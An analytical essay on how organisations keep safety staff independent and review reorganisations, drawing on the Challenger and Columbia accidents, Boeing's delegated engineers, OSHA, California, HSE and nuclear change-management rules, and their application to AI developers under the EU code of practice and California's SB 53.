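Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings. Its engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had got past the first ring and left jet-black grease behind it.

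The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from the people involved. The first call between Thiokol and NASA began at 5.45 p.m. on 27 January 1986. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay. He thought that Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, should know. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

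A second call began at 8.45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with seals colder than 53°F. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled, but that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, protested that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under that rule.

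Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

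At 10 p.m. the engineers almost had the authority to hold the launch, because Hardy would not overrule their company. But that authority belonged to Thiokol, so the engineers had it only while their managers spoke for them. After Thiokol reversed its position, NASA's managers heard that the company supported the launch, but not that its engineers still opposed it. An AI developer could lose the same information if a review panel sends up a single agreed recommendation. For instance, OpenAI's chief executive could hear that the Safety Advisory Group supports a launch when several members oppose it, unless the record of the group's reasoning includes their dissent.

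The concern could also have reached Aldrich through Mulloy, who phoned him at about 11.30 p.m. to warn that rough seas might prevent NASA from recovering the boosters' parachutes. Mulloy didn't mention the seals, because he considered them a matter for his own level that Thiokol and Marshall had settled. At 5 a.m. Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, much the same thing. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

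The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Officials find it easier to say this after an accident, and Vaughan found that top managers already knew the seals were eroding. But erosion was a much weaker warning than the manufacturer's advice against launching, and a manager who heard that advice would at least have had to answer it.

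### The silent safety programme

NASA had safety staff throughout this period, but nobody thought to invite any of them to the teleconference. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff, and it titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program".

The official with overall responsibility for safety was the chief engineer in Washington, who had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on shuttle safety and reliability, and another spent 10%. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. Inviting a Marshall reliability engineer to the call might therefore not have changed much, because he would have had to side with Thiokol against Hardy, his own department's second-in-command.

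Safety staff could have done more in the two years before the call. In the first nine shuttle flights, inspectors had found one problem with the seals in the boosters' main joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half had some seal erosion or gas leakage in those joints. Nobody put the figures together. Marshall's head of reliability said afterwards that the trend "just jumps off the page at you". On the night of the call, NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he didn't have the data to do so. A safety office that had been tracking the trend might have given him that data, and might have forced a redesign long before the call.

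NASA had cut and reorganised this staff after it declared the shuttle operational in 1982, apparently because managers expected routine flights to need less checking. A crew safety panel, which had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, ceased to exist when its chairman retired. NASA merged it into another body that took over neither its members nor its work. Safety staff also gave up some of their own access. In 1983 the safety director in Houston submitted a change that ended the requirement for Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the programme managers above it. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system. His case is useful to remember when a company describes a change as a simplification that its own safety team requested.

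### Columbia, after the first redesign

The Rogers Commission wanted NASA to have a safety office that was independent of the programmes, with a head who reported directly to the administrator and had direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office within weeks. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head never got direct authority over the safety staff at the field centres, who still depended on the programmes for their funding.

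In 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", because the safety offices at its centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA didn't centralise the funding. In 1996 it handed a single contractor much of the shuttle's daily operation and much of the responsibility for safety. An advisory panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough.

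On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven astronauts. In this case, engineers tried to influence a decision made after the launch. An AI developer is in a similar position when it gets a worrying report about a model its customers are already using.

Programme managers refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. Their analysis took 40 minutes to present at one meeting but got only three minutes when the managers in charge of the mission met. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, an example of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

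The safety staff raised no objection, which the board attributed partly to how they were funded. A programme "bought" safety services from the NASA centre that supported it, so the safety experts depended for their pay on the managers they were checking. One official in Houston represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once. Before each launch, he organised a review in which he was expected to independently judge his own work. Safety staff could approve the programme's analysis without scrutiny, or they could argue in a committee where the other side nearly always had more information.

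The analysis had also suffered because Boeing was moving the work of estimating debris damage from California to Houston. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Managers drew up a transition plan but didn't complete it, and the training of the replacements was uneven. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without supervision from California. The debris was about 400 times larger than the objects their model was designed for, but nobody in Houston asked the California team for help.

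Someone assessed this reorganisation beforehand and correctly predicted the danger, but it arose anyway. It is less clear how much the transfer contributed to the loss. An experienced engineer would probably have warned against using the model, but the managers had decided that the foam was harmless before any analysis began, and they might have dismissed a better analysis too.

### What the board wanted, and what NASA built

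The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority, a group of engineers responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only they could grant waivers, and they would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and line authority over all of the shuttle's safety staff. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick, explained, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

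The board's plan goes much further than moving safety staff to another department. Under the old system, a programme manager could approve a flight with a known fault even if the safety office objected. Under the plan, he would first have to convince someone whose job didn't depend on the launch date that the fault was acceptable.

In a later review that applied the board's lessons to the whole agency, NASA agreed that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. It then set up a looser arrangement than the board had described. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains how NASA's administrator now delegates two lines of authority. Programme managers hold one and answer for the project as a whole. The other is held by technical authorities, who are selected individuals in engineering, safety and mission assurance, or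 health and medicine. They are responsible for overseeing the same projects independently, and at least some of them have funding that the programmes don't control.

The technical authorities also manage formal dissent, the process for someone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA training slides, limits it to people who have a sound rationale, think the issue is important enough for higher management to review, and specifically ask for the process. Someone who would have done it differently but "can live with it" doesn't qualify.

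According to a briefing by NASA's chief engineer's office, the two sides then present their views together to the next level of management, and people at least two levels above the original decision hear about the dispute. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal up to the administrator but cannot veto the decision. The administrator, who is responsible for NASA's schedule and budget as well as its safety, therefore settles the hardest cases.

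If somebody had invoked this rule, Reinartz could not have kept Thiokol's concern at his own level. But the rule depends on somebody invoking it, and the people who had lost the argument stayed silent when Reinartz asked for disagreement. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say, that managers were entitled to decide, and that there was no point in doing more. Ten hours before a launch, a tired engineer whose employer has just overruled him may not ask for a formal process, especially if the form goes to people he has never met. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy has the same weakness because it depends on an employee being willing to use it.

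The two lines aren't always cleanly separated, either. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, from the arrangement's early years, allowed the project manager in some cases to concur in the choice of the engineering authority. The authority could also hold one of the project's senior engineering posts, as long as the centre wrote certain safeguards into its plan. NASA considered this compatible with the principle that nobody should grade their own work. Holding both roles keeps the authority close to the project, but an engineer who helped choose a design and then rules on a waiver for it is surely grading some of his own work.

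### How well has it worked?

There is little public evidence on how well technical authority works, and most of it comes from NASA itself. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a decision memo from an internal efficiency review, records that officials first recommended narrowing the scope of the formal authority. They dropped the idea after reading colleagues' comments, and kept the independent funding. That suggests the arrangement still had defenders at NASA 15 years after Columbia. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), which followed, asked for a plan to address the risk that the health and medical authority would be underfunded. Separate funding protects safety staff from the manager of the project they check, but whoever sets the separate budget can still underfund them.

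The shuttle's safety record is weak evidence of whether the technical authorities made flights safer. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 flights safely. It had also fixed much of the foam problem by then, so even a real improvement might have had little to do with the technical authorities.

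In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim administrator a letter of formal dissent, Flying reported. They objected to "rapid and wasteful changes" that they blamed on the White House, and said fear was silencing staff. The letter was about policy rather than a particular launch, so it doesn't test technical authority. But a dissent process needs people who believe they can use it safely, and the signatories evidently doubted that their colleagues did.

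### Boeing's delegated engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. For Boeing's aircraft, it delegates much of the checking to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who draw a Boeing salary but are supposed to judge the evidence as the FAA would. The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually, but under an arrangement dating from 2009, Boeing selects them and manages them in a unit of its own. Delegation helps because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could.

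Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an old design, because that was faster and cheaper than starting again, and added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare situations, but later expanded what it could do and let it rely on a single sensor. At each step, somebody assessed the change as acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

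The US House transportation committee's report, published in September 2020, found that cost and schedule pressure had shaped the programme and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but even half that share reporting pressure would be alarming among staff acting for a regulator.

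The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew of the test and had a direct duty to the FAA, but apparently none of them reported it. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had objected and been overruled. The committee's account doesn't establish why the representatives didn't tell the FAA. They may have been afraid, or they may have assumed, as Boeing did, that ordinary pilots would respond within a few seconds.

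In September 2019, Boeing's chief executive announced that engineers would report to the chief engineer, who reported to him. Until then, most engineers had answered mainly to the business managers of the aircraft they worked on. Boeing also created a safety organisation and a board committee on safety, and it later restructured the unit of authorised representatives. In terms of the five links, these changes were a serious attempt to improve both independence and escalation.

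A panel of outside experts, whose review Congress had ordered, reported in February 2024 that restructuring the unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with authorised representatives or retaliate against them. But the new structure still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. The panel was describing opportunities for retaliation, which doesn't prove that managers had used them. Even without seeing a colleague punished, though, a representative can realise that someone in the business influences his pay. The panel also found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of its staff on safety culture.

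A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Factory workers had taken the panel out and put it back without its bolts, so the accident is better evidence about the factory than about the reporting line of the engineers who certify designs. Critics nonetheless took it as proof that Boeing's reforms had failed.

Boeing's 2019 change and NASA's new safety office in 1986 were better than nothing, but both changed the top of the reporting line while leaving some financial control in place. At NASA the programmes still paid for the safety staff at the centres, and at Boeing pay and job security remained a way to put pressure on the representatives. Both organisations also had safety staff and procedures when their disasters happened, so an outsider can't learn much from the existence of a safety department or a change in who it reports to.

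### Too far from the work

NASA's investigators complained that safety staff were too close to the programme, but the Columbia board also found that the engineers responsible for the safety of the shuttle as a whole were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. In 1986 the Rogers Commission had found that a large safety staff in Houston lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware, which included the boosters. A more independent boss would have made it easier for these people to object, but they would still have known too little to do it well.

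The board also worried that quality inspectors at Kennedy Space Center might become too "familiar" with the work to judge it, because they belonged to the department that prepared the shuttles for flight. Either side of the argument about Google's or OpenAI's reorganisations could find support in the same chapter.

The board's solution was to give the independent role to engineers with their own technical work. Its example was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, where the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than only a separate department that checks them. Senior headquarters staff regularly rotate into field posts to stay familiar with operations, and the director serves at least eight years. The programme had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. AI developers would find this hard to copy in full, because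 a naval reactor design lasts for decades, while a director serving eight years at an AI company would see perhaps a dozen generations of models.

The board's other example is a closer fit. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre that works for the US Air Force, independently verifies each Air Force space launch. Its staff follow a rocket from the design requirements to the review after the flight, using their own laboratories and analysis, and tell the Air Force in a formal letter whether the vehicle is ready. The board reported that 2.9% of the launches checked this way failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. Much of that gap may come from differences in the rockets and budgets, so it doesn't show how much independent checking helps. But the corporation can be both independent and well informed, because it can do its own tests and doesn't answer to anyone with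 a launch date to meet. The roughly 90 people whom Google moved out of DeepMind in 2026 would be in a similar position only if they can still run their own tests on Gemini while its developers are training it.

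## How do hazardous industries review a reorganisation before making it?

Boeing moved its debris analysis to Houston before Columbia's last flight, even though NASA had predicted danger from the move. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites have tried to make such predictions routine and give them some influence over decisions. They use management of change, which requires a review of a planned change's safety effects before the change is made. Engineers developed it for pipes and pumps, and companies and regulators later extended it to staffing and organisational structure.

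### From pumps to people

American plants have had to review changes to equipment since 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. If a refinery replaces a worn pump with one that meets the same design specification, the rule treats the new pump as a "replacement in kind" and exempts it from review. If the refinery wants a more powerful pump, it first has to set out the technical reason for the change, the effect on safety and health, the operating procedures that need rewriting, the time the change needs and who must authorise it. It also has to train the affected staff before it restarts the process, and update its records. The same requirements were in force in August 2026, according to the government's online code of regulations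 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*).

Changes in staff are harder to review than changes in equipment, because a job has no design specification to compare a replacement with. Suppose the refinery replaces an engineer who has worked there for 20 years with a newcomer who has the same degree. On the organisation chart this is a replacement in kind, but the newcomer doesn't know which gauge sticks in cold weather or which operator plays down problems. The loss may also go undetected, because there may be no equivalent of the flow meter that reveals a weak pump.

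The Health and Safety Executive gave much the same explanation in its 2003 guidance sheet. Its inspectors had seen that employers often analysed organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to plant, because they understood the effects less well and had no generally accepted way to assess them. However, the American chemical industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had issued a tool kit, *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change* (1998), which BP could have used when it took over Texas City.

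### What American law covers

In March 2007, after investigating the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA amend its process safety rule to make companies review three kinds of organisational change that could affect process safety: mergers and other major reorganisations, changes in staff numbers or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts.

OSHA replied that its rule already covered such changes, and explained how in a memorandum to its regional offices, *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009). According to the memorandum, a company needs a review if a reorganisation leads, or could reasonably lead, to a change in process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. For example, if a plant cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the company has to review the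 cut and perhaps rewrite the procedures. A large cut in the maintenance budget needs a review if it means testing equipment less often.

Changes that touch none of the five items need no review. Fairfax's example is a change among corporate or administrative staff whose duties don't relate to operations or maintenance. The exemption is reasonable for a payroll department, but BP might have claimed it for the corporate group that wrote Amoco's safety standards. OSHA could have answered that the standards governed maintenance, and it's hard to say who would have won. Esso's move of its engineers away from Longford would also have been hard to classify under American rules, because much of what the engineers contributed was conversation, which a company can lose without changing any written procedure.

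CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) classed OSHA's answer as an "unacceptable response" because a memorandum is much less permanent than an amended rule, and because a company punished for skipping a review that the rule doesn't explicitly require might win an appeal on the grounds that it had no fair warning. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, published a similar complaint from the employers' side, that neither the rule nor its appendix of recommendations mentions organisational change.

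Few managers may know about the memorandum. A lawyer at Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, guessed in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel professionals had read it. A rule that mentioned reorganisations would be easier to find.

By March 2025, companies, industry bodies and regulators had dealt with 25 of the CSB's 26 recommendations on Texas City to its satisfaction, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Only this recommendation was still open. OSHA has a wider revision of the rule in progress, but in September 2025 it moved the revision to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The law firm Orr & Reno explains that OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action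 on such items within 12 months, and the revision was still on the list in 2026. Nearly twenty years after the recommendation, American companies' duty to review a reorganisation still depends on how a rule about chemicals and equipment is interpreted.

### Stricter rules for California's refineries

California requires oil refineries to appoint a team to assess certain staffing changes before making them. The regulation, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, applies when a refinery plans to cut staff, lower employees' grades, change the length of shifts or increase anyone's responsibilities by 15% or more. It covers changes that last more than 90 days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety or emergency response, so refineries must assess cuts to safety staff as well as to equipment operators.

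The team first checks that the job descriptions of everyone affected are accurate. It then writes up the proposed change, the factors it considered, its findings and its recommendations, including an analysis of issues such as fatigue, training and task complexity. If there is a union, it can choose the employees who take part. Finally, the refinery manager or a delegate certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the assessment is accurate. Putting their name on the certificate might make the manager read the assessment more carefully.

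The percentages make the rule easy to enforce but also fairly easy to get around. Two successive 14% increases raise the workload by about 30%, yet each is below the threshold, and the rule's section on organisational change doesn't explain how to count them together. The section also doesn't list a new reporting line among the changes that require a review. A refinery could put its whole safety department under the production manager without a review, as long as it kept the same people, grades, shifts and duties. In January 2026, the state proposed amendments to the refinery rule, including new definitions of "employee representative" and "major change" (California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, *Notice of Proposed Action*, 2026).

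Contra Costa County, which regulates refineries east of San Francisco, comes closer to covering that case. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024) calls for a review when the responsibilities of a health and safety post change, even if the number of posts doesn't. The review team has to explain what the change is meant to achieve, why it will work and why it is necessary now. Explaining the timing is useful because it reveals any deadline behind the change.

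If the managers go ahead against the team's findings, the record must make that clear. In the county's example, the team thinks removing a post would harm safety in a way nobody can fix, and the managers think they can fix it. The managers can still remove the post, but the record will show that the team warned them.

### How a British review works

The Health and Safety Executive's sheet is wider in scope, covering offshore and onshore oil, gas and chemical sites, and also applies to railways and nuclear sites. It lists changes to reporting relationships among those that can affect safety, along with mergers, outsourcing, losing key people, and centralising or dispersing a function. It recommends giving every reorganisation at least some thought, because even one with no obvious link to safety may affect it indirectly. *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment)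 during organisational change* (2020), later guidance from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, gives moving specialists away from a facility as an example of a large organisational change, because it limits people's chances to work together on site.

The British method has three steps, the first of which comes before any risk assessment. The company makes a senior and influential manager responsible for the safety side of the change, so that it doesn't fall to someone too junior to object. It records who will assess the change, who will approve it and who will check the work, and it requires a higher level of approval for changes that matter more to safety. Staff help make the decisions because they know how the work is really done. Managers who are enthusiastic about a plan or short of money find it hard to be objective, so the regulator advises companies to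 have independent experts, from inside or outside the company, review the plans and assessments.

The second step is the risk assessment, which is mostly mapping, work the regulator calls "painstaking". The company lists everyone the change affects, every task they do, and the skills and time each task needs, then assigns each task an owner in the new structure. The tasks include paperwork, emergency duties and anything else outside the daily routine.

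In an invented example, a plant with two safety engineers wants to manage with one. Mapping their work shows that one does 26 hours of essential work a week and the other 24, so whoever stays would have 50 hours of work in a 40-hour week. It also shows that in a gas leak one of them shuts down the unit while the other accounts for the staff, and one person can't do both at once. Finally, it shows that one of them has been checking the contractors' gas detectors every Friday, although this isn't in her job description and her manager didn't know. The plant could still cut the post, but it would first have to move ten hours of work elsewhere, train a shift leader for the emergency role and assign the Friday check to somebody.

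For bigger changes the company also tests the new structure against emergencies, on paper or in an exercise, because a structure that works in normal operation can fail in an emergency. Contra Costa suggests listing the tasks an operator would do in an emergency and the time each one takes. Its example is an operator who has to run up to the fifth deck to turn a valve, down to the first deck to turn another, and back up to check a level.

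The assessment covers the organisation the company wants to end up with. The third step covers the risks of getting there, which the regulator wants companies to consider separately. Even a plan to cut staff usually means more work for a while, because people have to learn new jobs and write new procedures while still doing their old jobs. The company should therefore make the changes in stages, arrange cover and have experienced people work alongside anyone with new safety duties. It should also set criteria in advance for when it is safe to switch to the new organisation, and it shouldn't cut staff or reorganise until it has done everything the assessment called for.

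The checks continue after the reorganisation, since its effects may not show for six months to a year. The regulator advises companies to pick measures that give early warning, such as overtime or the maintenance backlog, and to start recording them before the change so that they have a baseline. If the results are bad, managers should be ready to reverse the decision, "however uncomfortable this might be".

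Employers don't have to follow the sheet, but those who do will meet their general legal duties. Some British employers had stricter duties when the regulator wrote it. The most hazardous onshore chemical sites had to revise the safety report they submit to the authorities if a reorganisation could significantly affect the control of major accidents. Railway operators needed the regulator to accept organisational changes as part of their safety case.

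In 2013 the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, published a book of guidelines on managing organisational change. The guidelines include a company-wide standard for doing this, and they treat working conditions, staff turnover, the allocation of tasks, hierarchy and company policy as separate kinds of change. The distinction is useful because each kind does harm differently. For example, turnover removes knowledge, whereas a change of hierarchy can stop knowledge the company still has from reaching the person who decides.

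### Nuclear sites

Britain's nuclear operators need a licence, and breaking one of its conditions is an offence. Licence Condition 36 requires them to control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the licences, and its *Licence Condition 36* sets out the details. An operator has to grade each change by its significance for safety, write a justification that the change is safe and, where appropriate, send the justification to ONR. If ONR orders the operator to halt a change, the operator can't resume it without ONR's consent. An outside body with no stake in the reorganisation can therefore stop it, which neither California nor OSHA's memorandum provides for.

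Nuclear operators also have a document close to the missing design specification for people. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes how the operator uses it to show that its structure, staffing and skills are enough to manage nuclear safety across its whole business. Reviewers start from this baseline when they assess a change, so they don't have to work out who does what while the reorganisation is under way. Operators following the industry's own good practice guide (Nuclear Institute, 2025) also look for vulnerabilities in the baseline, presumably including skills that only one person has, and for ways to reduce them.

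If a company divides a large reorganisation into small enough pieces, a grading system can rate each one as minor. Ten moves of three engineers are each minor, but together they move 30. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) expanded its advice on large or complex changes to include a strategy paper, an overarching review and further reviews of implementation. Having to review the whole change makes it harder for a company to treat each piece as minor.

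INSAG-18 is a 2003 report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body. It advised senior managers to assess the safety effects of organisational changes beforehand, in more depth for the more important ones. At the time, newly competitive electricity markets were pushing these managers to cut costs. The report is only advice, but it was written for the executives who order reorganisations, whereas many safety guides are for the staff affected by them.

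### Guarantees that outlast a reorganisation

The US nuclear regulator also limits what a reorganisation may do, whether or not anyone reviews it. Under Appendix B to its reactor licensing rules (10 CFR Part 50), the staff who check the quality of safety-related work must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. They must also have the authority to identify problems and verify that they are fixed. Companies can choose their own structure, but the people responsible for the quality programme must have direct access to the managers they need.

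Appendix B sets a condition that every structure has to meet, so an inspector can check it at any time, including years after a move that nobody thought to review. A review covers only a particular move, and a careless or hurried reviewer can misjudge whether it is safe. The EU's rule on removing a bank's head of risk is similar to Appendix B, though it protects one person's job rather than a whole group's independence. The word "sufficient" weakens Appendix B, because a company could argue that staff who report to a plant manager with a generation target are independent enough, and the regulator would have to prove otherwise.

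California gives refinery workers two guarantees that are easier to check. The qualified operator in charge of a unit has the authority to shut it down because of a safety hazard, and any employee can report a hazard anonymously. The refinery must answer written reports within 30 days. These guarantees are two of the five links, hold authority and an escalation route, and the refinery must preserve both however it rearranges its departments.

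### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What triggers a review | Who assesses | Who approves | Conditions for going ahead | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA rule, as read in 2009 | A reorganisation that changes chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities | The employer decides | Whoever the employer's procedure names | Safety effects considered; affected staff trained | None specific to the change |
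| California refineries | Fewer staff, lower grades, new shift lengths or 15% more duties, for over 90 days | A team, with employees taking part | Refinery manager or delegate | Written assessment; affected staff informed | Audit of the whole programme every three years |
| Contra Costa County | Staff cuts, or more or different duties, including in safety posts | A team including employees and their representatives | Management, with any disagreement recorded | Answers to each harm the team found; staff trained | Evaluation by a team, ideally within a year |
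| Health and Safety Executive guidance | Any change that may affect control of a major hazard, including reporting lines | Managers and staff, with independent challenge | Senior managers; a higher level for bigger changes | Criteria set in advance; required actions complete | Planned review, for example after six months to a year |
| Licence Condition 36 | Any change to structure or resources that may affect safety | The operator, starting from its baseline | The operator, though ONR can halt the change | Written justification that the change is safe | Baseline kept up to date |

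In every scheme the company approves its own reorganisation, usually through the managers who proposed it or their superiors. Contra Costa makes disagreement visible and the Health and Safety Executive adds independent challenge, but only ONR can overrule the company before an accident. OSHA can cite a company that skipped a review, and Fairfax tells inspectors to consider a citation also where a company did a review in response to a known hazard but delayed the necessary fixes. But a citation comes after the company has broken the rule, and perhaps long after.

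### Do the reviews work?

The accidents in the previous two sections indicate where the process can fail, though not how often. Esso and BP skipped reviews that their own rules required. BP did review the extra duties it gave its control-room operators, and NASA assessed the move to Houston, but neither fully acted on its findings.

Better forecasting would not have helped in these last two cases. NASA needed a condition that stopped the transfer until the new analysts were ready, such as a set number of analyses under supervision from California. Following the British advice to complete the required actions before reorganising would have done this.

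Contra Costa's guidance draws on the county's own audits, which found that job descriptions and operating procedures generally don't capture what experienced people know. The county now encourages, but doesn't require, companies to record that knowledge before someone leaves or changes post. The audits' finding suggests that a review that relies only on the personnel department's files will miss the informal work that mapping is supposed to find.

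A better test would compare overtime and maintenance backlogs before and after each reorganisation, both at refineries in Contra Costa and at similar refineries elsewhere. Explosions are too rare, and the refineries too few, to compare explosion rates. The refineries would differ in many other respects, so even a clear gap between the two groups wouldn't prove that the reviews had caused it.

One complaint about these reviews is that they become paperwork, and the workload at the Texas City refinery makes that believable. Its process safety group had to oversee 300 to 400 reviews of technical changes per person each year, or more than one every working day, on top of its other duties. If a company with that workload also reviewed every change of job title, the reviews of dangerous changes would get even less attention.

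Contra Costa tries to prevent this by encouraging companies to screen every change briefly and save the full review for those that need it. It also warns teams not to treat a checklist as absolute, but to use it to start a discussion. Screening brings back the problem of small changes that add up, and the screener may be under pressure to let a change skip the full review. Screening is still better than giving every change the same shallow review.

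The other complaint is that reviews block useful change. A company that wants to move its engineers back to the plant has to do the same review as one that wants to move them away, and the plant goes without them during the review. The Health and Safety Executive recognises that a reorganisation is often a chance to improve safety, and asks companies to look for opportunities as well as risks. But a review starts only when someone proposes a change, so a company can keep a bad structure indefinitely without having to justify it.

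An organisation can also deteriorate without anyone deciding to change it. HSE's web page *Why is organisational change an issue?* gives the example of an ageing workforce in an apparently static organisation. If four of a plant's six experienced inspectors retire over five years and the company leaves the posts empty, there may be no proposal for anyone to review. A company that only reviews proposals might not notice the loss until it has an accident, but a nuclear operator ought to notice earlier because its baseline lists the skills it needs and the people who have them.

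## What should an AI developer do before moving its safety staff?

Before a British nuclear operator moves its safety engineers, it must justify the change in writing. The EU's code of practice and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require AI developers to do the same before moving their evaluators. A developer may have to report or publish the change afterwards, but usually only if the move makes its published safety framework inaccurate.

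### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring a review. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice finalized in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. A company that follows the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* writes a framework that describes, among other things, who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk. It has to keep that description current, record how and why it changed, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days of confirming it.

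The AI Office should therefore receive notice and a reason if a company abolishes a post named in its framework. A move that leaves the framework's text accurate triggers none of these duties, nor does it trigger OpenAI's own update procedures.

One clause that could apply before a move requires a company to reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence "has been or will be materially undermined". A plan that would leave nobody to run a required test seems to meet that condition. But the clause's examples are new ways of developing models, serious incidents and changes in the models' risks, and none is about staff. The company also decides for itself whether it has reasonable grounds.

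The code is more specific about who should do what. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executives who run research or products are responsible for managing risk and a different executive, who runs neither research nor product development, is responsible for monitoring it. This makes the people closest to the models manage the risk and has their work checked by someone with no launch to protect.

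OpenAI's merger in July 2026 put safety under a vice-president of research. If she were also the company's monitoring executive under the code, OpenAI couldn't rely on the presumption that its responsibilities are clear. It may have given that role to someone else, and it could also show that its responsibilities are clear in another way. The code itself is optional too, since companies can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

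The code's reports on individual models may be more useful to a regulator than its rules on structure. Each report describes how the company decided to go ahead and what access and resources its internal evaluators had. The AI Office could compare reports from before and after a reorganisation. If the evaluators had 20 days with the earlier model and six with the later one, for example, it could ask why. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, so it can demand an answer.

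American state laws contain less about structure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework covering their internal governance practices. If they make a "material modification" to it, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so it's unclear whether a new reporting line would count even if the framework described the old one.

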